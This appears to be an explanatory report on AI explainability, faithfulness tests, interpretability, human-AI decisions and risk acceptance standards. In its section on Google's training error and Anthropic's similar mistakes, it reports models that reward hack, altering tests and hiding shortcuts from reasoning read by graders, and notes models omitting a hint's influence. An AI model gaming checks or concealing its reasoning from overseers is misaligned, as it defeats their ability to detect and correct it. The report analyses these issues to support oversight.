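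An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually caused the output, rather than just giving a plausible story. Completeness does not establish faithfulness, because many different sets of scores add up to 60. Researchers usually test faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring parts of the text and measuring how far the output falls (comprehensiveness), then keeping only those parts and measuring how much of the output remains (sufficiency). If deleting the sentence about the crack lowers the chance of a refund by 5 points instead of 45, the score for that sentence is misleading.

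A sound method can fail this test too. Suppose the complaint mentions the crack twice, and either mention is enough to raise the chance from 30 to 90 per cent. SHAP, a popular method, averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added, so it gives each mention 30 points. Deleting one mention leaves the chance at 90 per cent, although both scores are correct by SHAP's definition. According to the survey, the various tests of faithfulness are not equivalent, and methods built to satisfy completeness trivially pass a completeness test.

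Deletion can also leave text unlike anything in the model's training data, so a change in the output may only show how the model handles mangled sentences. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The attribution's scores must predict the effects of a specified set of changes to within a tolerance, ξ, and training must have prepared the model for such changes. A regulator could use ξ as a threshold, but the definition fixes neither its value nor the set of changes.

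Testers can track the decision a refund system produces, but when the output is a paragraph, they need a way to judge whether the altered version still makes the same statement. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a second model to check whether the new text implies the original sentence. On a set of biographies, this method identified influential sentences better than the model being tested did when asked to explain itself. But after a tester deletes the source of a sentence, a model can often write much the same sentence from memory, which limits what the removal test can show.

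Attribution identifies the inputs that influenced a model's output, but it cannot show how the model used them. The phrase "the kettle arrived cracked" could score highly whether the model carefully applied the retailer's terms or simply paid whenever the word "cracked" appeared.

### Analysis of internal representations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can examine the computation itself. The model converts the text of a complaint into long lists of numbers called activations. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, perhaps "damage in transit". At this point the label is only a guess from correlation, so they test it by turning the feature up or down, a technique called steering, and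 checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 such features with the measured effects of steering them. The correlation between a feature's score and the size of its effect was 0.256 in one set-up and 0.279 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores did not reliably show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. An auditor could use them to decide which features to examine first, but not to report that a feature counted against a customer.

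Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, defend this field, which researchers call interpretability, but criticise its record. They argue that nobody can fully establish a model's objectives without examining its internals. They cite a practical use of such work, Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of Claude. But many studies cover small models or the prediction of a single next word, and most methods need access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which companies often keep secret. The findings can also be useless to the people who need them. For example, learning that two layers of the network interact won't tell a radiologist whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs.

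Internal analysis can reveal a cause that nobody thought to look for, and steering can confirm that it matters. But internal analysis cannot yet show that researchers have found every important cause. If it finds no sign that a customer's spelling affected the output, for example, that is only weak evidence that the spelling had no effect.

### Reading the written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Of the three kinds of evidence, this one takes the least effort to use, because an employee can just read it, but it is also the easiest to overrate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, warns that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without capturing the computations that influenced the output.

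A tester can check whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the hint changes the answer, the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports this test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

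In those cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier test by Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. All these models are now several generations old, or nearly so, and rates for the newest models may be quite different.

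A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it. That goes beyond the evidence, since a final answer usually leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, if the retailer's customer sees only the final answer, she gets a much poorer account than an employee who can read the reasoning.

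The scores also depend on the marking method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper by Young, applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search put the rate at 74.4 per cent, and a combination of keywords and AI judges put it at 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, applying a stricter rule that the hint had to matter to the reasoning, put it at 69.7 per cent. Taken together, these models would meet an 80 per cent minimum only under the second method. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the gap between methods was 30.6 percentage points.

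Even a perfect score would cover only the planted hint, and the same text could leave out other influences. Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that incomplete reasoning may still help people catch misconduct even if it doesn't match the model's computation. Text that reveals a shortcut is therefore informative, but text that mentions none is only weak evidence that the model didn't take one.

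People's explanations of their own decisions have a similar weakness. Phillips and colleagues cite experiments on "choice blindness", in which people gave reasons for choices they had never made. An employee who was asked why she refused the kettle claim might also give a sincere but false answer.

### Whether people understand an explanation

A faithful explanation is of little use to someone who can't follow it. Phillips and colleagues describe a test called forward simulation, in which people predict what a system will do with a new input. The retailer could give one group of employees 50 past decisions with explanations and another group the same decisions without them, then ask both groups to predict 50 new decisions. If the first group does better, the explanations have helped them understand the system.

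Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in a study Phillips and colleagues cite, found that people could sometimes predict a model better when they saw less of how it worked, perhaps because the extra information overloaded them. Asking people whether they find an explanation satisfying is easier than testing their predictions, but people can be satisfied with an explanation and still be unable to predict what the model will do.

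Explanations also need some stability. If the customer rewords her complaint and gets the same refusal for a different reason, she has little to base an appeal on. To test this, staff could reword 200 complaints, keep those where the decision stays the same, and count how often the main reason changes. Phillips and colleagues cite a similar method in which researchers add random noise to an input and measure how much the explanation changes. A system could easily get a high score dishonestly by always giving the same vague reason, such as "We considered all the circumstances."

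### Whether explanations improve decisions

When someone has to act on a system's advice, the most direct measure of an explanation is whether it helps them act correctly. A study has to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, because a correct prediction can raise accuracy even without an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates them by showing participants the system's help in stages. It treats it as an open question whether explanations improve decisions beyond what the prediction does or mainly change how confident people feel.

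*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions explained by a language model. With the prediction alone, 24 of 80 participants (30 per cent) were more accurate than the AI. The rate was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade. The analysis was exploratory, so it can't support a precise estimate of the harm, but it is a reason not to judge explanations by how convincing people find them.

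Help of this kind is most valuable when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested AI suggestions, not explanations, on 122 questions where confidence was low. Suggestions raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI got right. On the 76 it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The paper interprets this as overreliance. That term seems strong because people did not become less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, but the suggestions clearly helped less where people needed more help.

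*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reviews earlier research, which had mixed results. In one experiment, explanations of causes helped people notice when an AI was unreliable. But when a correct decision came with a flawed explanation, most participants tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision. Groups of people working with an AI often did better than people alone without beating the AI alone.

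On this evidence, an organisation can't assume that adding explanations will make its staff more accurate, so it would have to test the explanations on its own task. The refund customer, unlike the staff, doesn't make the decision. She needs an explanation that would let her spot a mistake and challenge it. A suitable test would give customers a mix of right and wrong refusals with their explanations, and measure how many of the wrong ones they contest.

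### Google's training error

In October 2026 Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning, so the training judged the reasoning as well as the result (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The company was using reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores many attempts and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might alter a test so that a broken program passes.

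A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. If the grader relies on the written reasoning to detect shortcuts, an attempt that takes a shortcut without mentioning it scores best, because it earns the reward without the penalty. Training then strengthens that behaviour, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

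The figure of 61 per cent measures a fall in open talk about shortcuts, not in shortcuts themselves. Suppose the run began with 100 hacks in a fixed number of tasks, and that the signs of hacking track the number of hacks. At the start, about 11 hacks would have been silent, meaning the reasoning did not mention them. By the end there would have been 126 hacks, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

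Google also examined a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning from the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the fall. Two runs are too few to predict the size of the effect in other models. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

During training, the model's reasoning mentioned shortcuts far less often, while its conduct got worse. If a regulator had capped such mentions, the model would have appeared to improve greatly. A threshold based on the text of a model's reasoning can therefore reward concealment, especially if developers train models to meet it. Requiring disclosure would not remove the problem. A model trained to mention every hint might learn to open each answer with a list of everything that could conceivably have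 influenced it. The list would pass Young's test but give readers almost no information.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the reasoning to the reward process in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, earlier error also affected Opus 4.6. The article credits Anthropic with reporting the errors openly, and one of its authors doubts that they are the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Even so, an outsider can't tell how much the training tidied these models' chains of thought.

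### Whether an accepted scale exists

Regulators have no accepted scale on which to set a general minimum for explainability. Orgad and colleagues find that interpretability research lacks agreed standards of success, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls validating faithfulness tests an open problem. More tests alone wouldn't solve this. The retailer can compare refund decisions with the answers experienced staff gave, but nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare its explanations with. Planted hints supply only one true reason at a time, in artificial conditions. A perfect faithfulness score also wouldn't make up for an explanation the customer can't understand.

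Narrower minimums are possible if they specify the kind of explanation, the test, who marks it, and what the system is used for. The retailer could require that, in at least 95 per cent of sampled refusals, correcting the problem given as the reason changes the decision. That would check the retailer's own system, but its score would not be directly comparable with that of a retailer that receives different complaints.

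For written reasoning, a rule about how developers train models may be easier to enforce than a score. A regulator could require developers to hide the reasoning from graders and to check that it stays hidden. Redwood Research suggests checking this by changing only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and seeing whether the grader's score changes. It also estimates that inspecting 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have exposed the Mythos error. That error affected 8 per cent of samples, so the chance of missing it would have been about 1 in 4,000. The earlier Opus error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so the same inspection would almost certainly have missed it.

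## Whether a reliable system also has to be explainable

A regulator with no accepted scale for explainability might require only reliability. Several philosophers defend a similar position on principle, arguing that an opaque system, one whose outputs nobody can explain, is acceptable if it works well enough. Most of their examples are medical systems that do one job, and the argument is weaker for general-purpose AI.

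### The argument that reliability is enough

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People already rely, with good reason, on medicines and expert judgements that nobody can fully explain.
2. What protects people is a low rate of harmful errors.
3. Requiring explanations can force an organisation to use a less accurate system, which makes more errors.
4. So an organisation may use a system that tests have shown to be reliable enough, whether or not anyone can explain its outputs.

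*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), a paper from Delft University of Technology, finds versions of this argument in three earlier works. London (2019) applies it to medicine, where doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. If a hospital rejects a more accurate system because it is opaque, it will miss some patients' diseases and give other patients needless tests. Krishnan (2020) considers what people want explanations for, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and argues that other methods can serve those purposes. For example, an auditor can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without knowing how the model reached them.

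The third work, *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021), has the fullest account of why anyone should believe the output of an opaque process. Durán and Jongsma call their view computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, even if the believer can't describe the process. Durán and Jongsma imagine "dose-AI", a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust a dose because a reliable system produced it. An unreliable system can have a run of good results by luck, so staff also need evidence that the results will continue.

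Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare the system's answers with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of a simplification. They can also look at how well similar systems have worked, and ask experts, in this case oncologists.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a system's output only raises the question of whether to trust the explanation. If the hospital adds a second program that displays the variables behind each dose, staff need a reason to trust the display, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. This is a fair objection to accepting explanations untested. But testers can check whether the display shows the variables that actually determined the dose, so tests can justify trust in an explanation, just as they do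 for dose-AI.

Their own conclusion is narrower than the one in the list. They hold that an algorithm's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its result, but doesn't by itself justify acting on it. If a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both put safety first, and we can't tell from the algorithm's error rate which of them is right.

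### Opaque medicines and opaque people

Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, and that understanding the mechanism contributes little to that trust.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that many algorithms change as they receive new data, while aspirin works the same way every year. A hospital could address this by freezing the version it tested and repeating the tests before each update. The comparison with medicines then works fairly well for a system with one job, but badly for a general assistant, because regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, and nobody tests a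 drug for every complaint a patient might have.

Defenders of opaque systems also compare them with people. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) asks whether a loan officer who refuses a mortgage knows every factor behind her decision and how much each one weighed. American lending law requires her to give only the main reasons, such as a low credit score or high debts, so that the applicant can correct a mistake or improve his next application. Debevoise concludes that AI can already match the human standard for most decisions.

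This is a good argument against demanding a complete account of a model's workings, but a weaker one for demanding no explanation at all. The loan officer still has to give the main reasons for a decision, and those are hard to extract from a language model. The lawyers concede that a model's answer about why it produced an output will almost certainly be inaccurate. The officer's account may be inaccurate too, but her manager can question her, compare her answer with her other files, and discipline her. Her quirks also affect only the applications she handles, whereas a quirk in a popular model can affect applicants at every bank that uses it.

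### Reliability outside the tested conditions

Tests are evidence of a system's reliability only in the conditions they cover. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that rightly expects more severe cancers in patients from one postcode because there is a toxic factory there. Five years later the factory has closed, and the algorithm overestimates how serious those patients' cancers are, so surgeons remove tumours that would never have done harm. The mistake is hard to notice because nobody can tell which patients would have stayed well without surgery. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would expose it.

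Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply in *Response to our reviewers* that their list of evidence is open to additions, such as measures of a system's uncertainty, and that trust comes in degrees. A hospital could add regular retesting to the list, which would address the factory example if the test included the right comparison.

General-purpose AI has no fixed set of conditions to retest. Suppose a provider tests a system on 300 questions about mixing medicines and finds no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers were 1 per cent, the test would still find none about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so it can't confidently exclude rates much below 1 per cent. At a million such questions a month, a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that users' questions resemble the test questions, so it gives no estimate for questions about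 tax or tenancy law.

Under this objection, the argument's logic still holds, but no one has shown the reliability that its conclusion requires. The objection also doesn't prove that explanation is the remedy, because 300 faithful explanations of 300 good answers would not guarantee that the next answer is good either.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

However, an explanation can reveal that a system's success depends on something that will not last. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's anatomy. Such a model can score well at the hospital that supplied its training data and fail at one with different machines.

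Defenders can reply that a test at a second hospital would also catch the error, but that depends on somebody thinking to choose a hospital with different equipment. The explanation is valuable because testers can use it to decide where to look. Expert knowledge, one of Durán and Jongsma's four kinds of evidence, can rule out some bad systems without any explanation. Buijsman gives the example of software that scores criminality from photographs of faces, which experts can reject because faces don't indicate criminality. But an X-ray contains both medical signs and irrelevant marks, so a radiologist can't apply her expertise until she has some idea which the model used.

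In a well-known hospital case, a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was correct because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care would have put those patients in danger. People who think reliability is enough can answer that a system should be permitted only for the exact task on which testers have validated it, in this case predicting deaths under existing care. That restriction is much harder to maintain with a general-purpose model.

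### Whether explanation costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules predicts arrest about as well. That model predicts arrest within two years for any defendant who is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences.

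The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Simplicity can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data, but understandable models helped the team find and correct faults in the data.

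*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, offers a general reason to expect such results. In many problems, a large number of different models predict almost equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains why one of those models is likely to be simple. Noise, the part of an outcome that no model can predict, leaves many models nearly tied for best. If models are represented as points in a space, with similar models close together, these near-best models can fill a region. If simple models lie close enough to any point in that region, at least one must fall inside it. The argument requires enough noise, and simple models that can approximate complex ones well.

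The evidence is strong for tabular data, such as a spreadsheet of ages and past offences, but not for language. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can answer whatever a user types. Babic and colleagues, who favour simple models where they work, doubt that developers can scale them up to text and images, and think an equally good simple model may sometimes not exist.

An organisation may be able to explain a particular decision even if it can't explain the model it uses. For example, a retailer could have a language model read each complaint and record the delivery date, the complaint date and the type of damage, then use a short list of rules to decide the refund. Staff still couldn't see how the model interpreted the complaint, but they could check the recorded facts against it, and the rules would give the customer a true reason for the decision.

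The third premise also does not distinguish between two ways of making a system explainable. Replacing a complex model with a simple one may reduce accuracy. Adding an explanation to the complex model afterwards leaves its outputs as accurate as before, and the usual drawback is that the explanation may misrepresent how the model produced them. Rudin notes that an explanation which matches the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and even one that matches in every case could rely on different factors from the model.

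### From an accurate system to an accurate decision

The second premise concerns errors that reach people, but developers usually measure errors in the system's output. Buijsman collects experiments in which the two differed. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. Participants with the AI's help got 53.9 per cent right, while those without it got 55.5 per cent. Participants who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

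Too much trust in an AI can do similar damage. In a study by Dell'Acqua (2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85 per cent accurate AI did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75 per cent accurate one.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues against the charge that favouring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". Clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. If they disregard the opaque system, its extra accuracy will not help their patients.

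None of this proves that explanations would improve people's decisions. Buijsman admits that standard explanations have done little to improve them, although a few studies found less overreliance when explanations were designed to make the AI's answer easy to check. He also accepts that if an opaque system produces better final decisions, its error rate is no reason to reject it. A defender of the reliability argument can therefore accept his evidence and measure the decisions people make with the system's help. The argument would still hold, but hospitals and employers would need different trials from the ones developers usually run.

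### Reasons owed to the person affected

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a man who would have defaulted. A lower error rate would not have helped him, but he may still have a claim to an explanation. Vredenburgh (2022), whose argument Buijsman sets out, bases that claim on informed self-advocacy, which requires people to know enough about the rules to plan their lives around them and enough about a decision to challenge it. Until the applicant knows the grounds for the refusal, he cannot tell whether it was a mistake he should appeal.

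Current explanation methods may not give a rejected loan applicant what he needs. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that they often fail to guide action, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or support judgements of blame, and that a legal duty to explain makes sense only if explanations can do these things. Babic and colleagues give the example of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around one applicant's case. The linear model approximates the original system only near that case, so advice such as "you would have got the loan with 10 per cent more income" may be wrong.

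The bank could instead publish the system's goals, data and error rates. Buijsman thinks this would help people object to the system as a whole, but it would not help the man show that the bank had misjudged his case, which is his most likely complaint.

### Alternatives to explaining the model

Babic and colleagues propose replacing explanation with justification. They distinguish the reasons that move someone to act from the reasons that count in favour of the act. A man who gives blood only to get a free infection test has a motive, but it doesn't justify putting other people at risk when he could have gone to his doctor. Courts already use this distinction when an appeal judge assesses the reasons in the trial judge's opinion, normally without investigating what really moved her.

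In Babic and colleagues' view, a hospital that places a patient low on the waiting list for a kidney owes him a moral justification, which might rest on need, the chance of a successful transplant, and the benefit to others. They doubt that software should decide between competing values, so people would have to work out the justification. They would most readily require justifications for decisions about scarce resources and other sensitive matters. In less serious cases, justifications would be available on request, and they would not be expected for every trade by a high-frequency trading system.

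A justification can hide the real cause of a decision. In the kettle refund case, the retailer could justify the refusal by the missed deadline, although the real cause was spelling, and it might meanwhile be paying late claimants who spelled well. Someone who reviewed only that refusal would never find out. Babic and colleagues would also examine the pattern of outcomes. In their example, a kidney transplant list puts 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health, and they find it hard to see how anyone could justify that. An organisation needs data on many decisions to examine such patterns, so justification depends on measurement as well as moral argument.

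Buijsman would require people to be able to explain the final decision without referring to the AI. An opaque system could then assist them as long as its output was not, in effect, the decision. He describes three arrangements:

- A sepsis system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, and doctors diagnose the patient from the test results.
- A radiologist and an AI examine each mammogram independently, and the patient has further tests if either of them flags it.
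- A health insurer's AI pays claims that score highly, and an employee decides all the others without its help.

The insurer's arrangement would suit the retailer. The system could pay clear claims, and an employee who had not seen its score could decide the rest and give her own reasons for any refusal. This takes more staff time than full automation. It also leaves some customers with an unexplained delay, because a score they never see sends their claims to an employee. Buijsman's proposal would do little for someone who consults a chatbot at home, where no trained person makes a separate decision.

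In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) propose centring regulation on validation, which means establishing that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They classify systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. Valid but opaque systems could be used under accountability and liability rules. Explainable systems not yet validated would stay in supervised trials, and regulators might ban some that are neither valid nor explainable. The proposal would require tests before and after release, independent auditors, shared standards and publicly funded test data, with human oversight as a fallback in sensitive uses.

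Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would still make developers invest in explanation where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. Their proposal is the easiest of the three to turn into an inspection regime, but it assumes that auditors can establish validity. The main difficulty for a general-purpose model is doing so when the system keeps changing, and the proposal leaves how far that is possible to future research.

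### A diagnostic aid and a benefits question

A hypothetical system looks for diabetic eye disease in scans. On 10,000 scans from the clinics that will use it, including 1,000 from patients with the disease, it misses 40 cases. Specialists reading the same scans miss 80 and raise the same number of false alarms as the system. The task is fixed, a later examination can confirm the answer, and the tests match the intended use.

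The reliability argument is strongest here. A patient whom the system wrongly clears has no reason to ask for an explanation, so only a low rate of missed cases protects her. A patient with a positive result can see a specialist, who examines her eyes and explains the diagnosis from what he finds, as Buijsman would want. Babic and colleagues would ask whether the missed cases fall mainly on one group of patients. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would want an independent audit and tests that continue after release. Internal explanations would still help the developer check that the system wasn't relying on the make of camera, but the clinics could reasonably use the system without them.

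A woman whose employer has cut her hours might ask a general assistant whether she can get help with her rent. If it wrongly tells her that her savings are too high and she doesn't apply, she has no refusal to appeal. The reliability argument gives her no grounds for relying on the assistant unless somebody has measured how often it answers such questions correctly under this year's rules where she lives.

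She would be better off with a reason she can check: the savings limit, the amount the assistant counted, and where the authority publishes the rule. It hardly matters whether this reason reflects the model's actual computation, because she can look up the rule and either find good evidence for the answer or discover that the model invented the rule. She is less likely to notice an omission, such as an exemption for money set aside for a funeral. For that she needs a human adviser or an assistant tested on such cases. The assistant could also tell her to apply anyway, so that the authority makes the final decision.

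An advice charity could make her case more like that of the eye scans by restricting the assistant to one benefit, testing it on 2,000 settled claims, and repeating the test whenever the rules or the model changed. If the authority used the assistant to refuse claims, a low error rate would no longer be enough, because the authority would owe each applicant the reasons for its decision.

### When each conclusion holds

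Reliability is enough without explainability when testers can compare a system's answers with known results under the conditions in which people will use it, and can repeat the comparison when the system or those conditions change. The tests must also cover the decisions people make with the system's help. If the organisation using the system owes anyone reasons for those decisions, it must be able to give true and sufficient ones without explaining how the model works.

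Explainability is required when the organisation cannot give those grounds any other way. Insisting on an interpretable model is also reasonable when one performs as well as the opaque alternative, because the third premise then fails. If testers suspect that a system relies on a misleading cue and their tests can't rule this out, they need at least enough explanation to investigate.

For many current uses of general-purpose AI, nobody has measured how reliable the system is at the task, and its explanations may not reflect how it reached its answer. In those uses, someone has to be able to check the answer before acting on it.

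## How an acceptable level is justified

Suppose the retailer has tested its refund system properly and found that it decides 2 per cent of complaints wrongly. At 10,000 complaints a month, that is 200 mistakes. To decide whether it may use the system, the retailer also needs an acceptance criterion. Other industries have developed several, and the same error rate can be acceptable under one criterion and unacceptable under another.

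### Fixed numerical targets

Aviation has the best-known target. The US rule for large aircraft, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. Sassofia (2024), a training company, explains that such a failure is so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of one type. In their guidance, regulators set the limit on the probability at about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

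The European version of the guidance explains where the number came from. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than aircraft already flying, so they allowed one such accident in ten million hours from all system faults together. They made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The target therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft.

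IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels for safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The standard uses one scale for functions that have to act no more than once a year (low demand) and another for those that act more often or all the time.

| Safety integrity level | Low demand: average probability of a dangerous failure each time the function has to act | High demand or continuous: average frequency of dangerous failures per hour |
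|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable, because the levels don't determine it. Suppose the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years, and the plant's owner will tolerate one explosion in 50,000 years. The valve may then fail no more than once in 5,000 demands, which falls within level 3.

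A fixed target is public, applies equally to every manufacturer, and gives designers a clear goal. Its main weakness is that it depends on a good method of checking whether it has been met. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a valve or a circuit from the known failure rates of its parts, but they have no comparable way to calculate how often a program will fail because of a design mistake. For software, aviation and IEC 61508 therefore rely on development methods that become stricter as the possible harm increases. A regulator that required a language model to fail less than once in a billion uses would be using aviation's number without the method that supports it in aviation.

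### As low as reasonably practicable

British courts defined "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an unsupported roadway fell on him. An employer has to weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may leave the risk in place only if these are grossly disproportionate to it. The justification is that people who create a risk for others should give up more to remove it than the added safety is worth.

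Suppose the retailer could send 1,500 doubtful claims a month to an employee. The check would cost €3,000 and prevent 80 of the 200 mistakes. If each mistake does €30 of harm, the check would prevent €2,400 of it. The cost is higher than the harm prevented, but not grossly higher, so the retailer would have to add the check.

The rule can leave a high risk in place if every way of reducing it is very expensive. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore combines the rule with numerical thresholds in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is normally intolerable. It usually expects no further action when the risk is below about 1 in a million.

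A harder problem for general-purpose AI is that developers often can't tell in advance how much a safety measure will reduce the risk, and there is always one more measure to try. Europe's legislators faced this problem when they drafted the AI Act. The European Commission wanted developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the Parliament wanted the Act to also consider what is reasonable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser, 2023) summarises a paper by Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino that favours the Parliament's approach.

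The main evidence comes from medical devices. The Commission had insisted that manufacturers reduce risks as far as possible, regardless of economic considerations, and had required a matching change to the international standard on risk management. Fraser and Bello y Villarino surveyed the industry's responses and found that manufacturers were unsure how far to reduce risks. The rule also seemed to encourage them to hide their cost-benefit analysis rather than abandon it. Manufacturers had an interest in a looser rule, so their complaints are weak evidence that the strict one failed. But any concealment matters, because a regulator can't challenge a trade-off that a company doesn't disclose.

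Under a reasonableness test, a developer could openly consider whether a measure is worth its cost, whether it would reduce the system's benefits, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Fraser acknowledges that these are value judgements, which need input from affected groups and guidance from regulators with the necessary expertise and legitimacy. The Act as passed requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", so what counts as acceptable is still an open question.

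### Best available technique

Regulators can also require whatever the best current technology achieves. European law does this for large factories, basing their pollution permits on the best techniques available on economically viable terms. This way, regulators don't have to estimate how much harm each tonne of pollution does, and the standard rises as technology improves.

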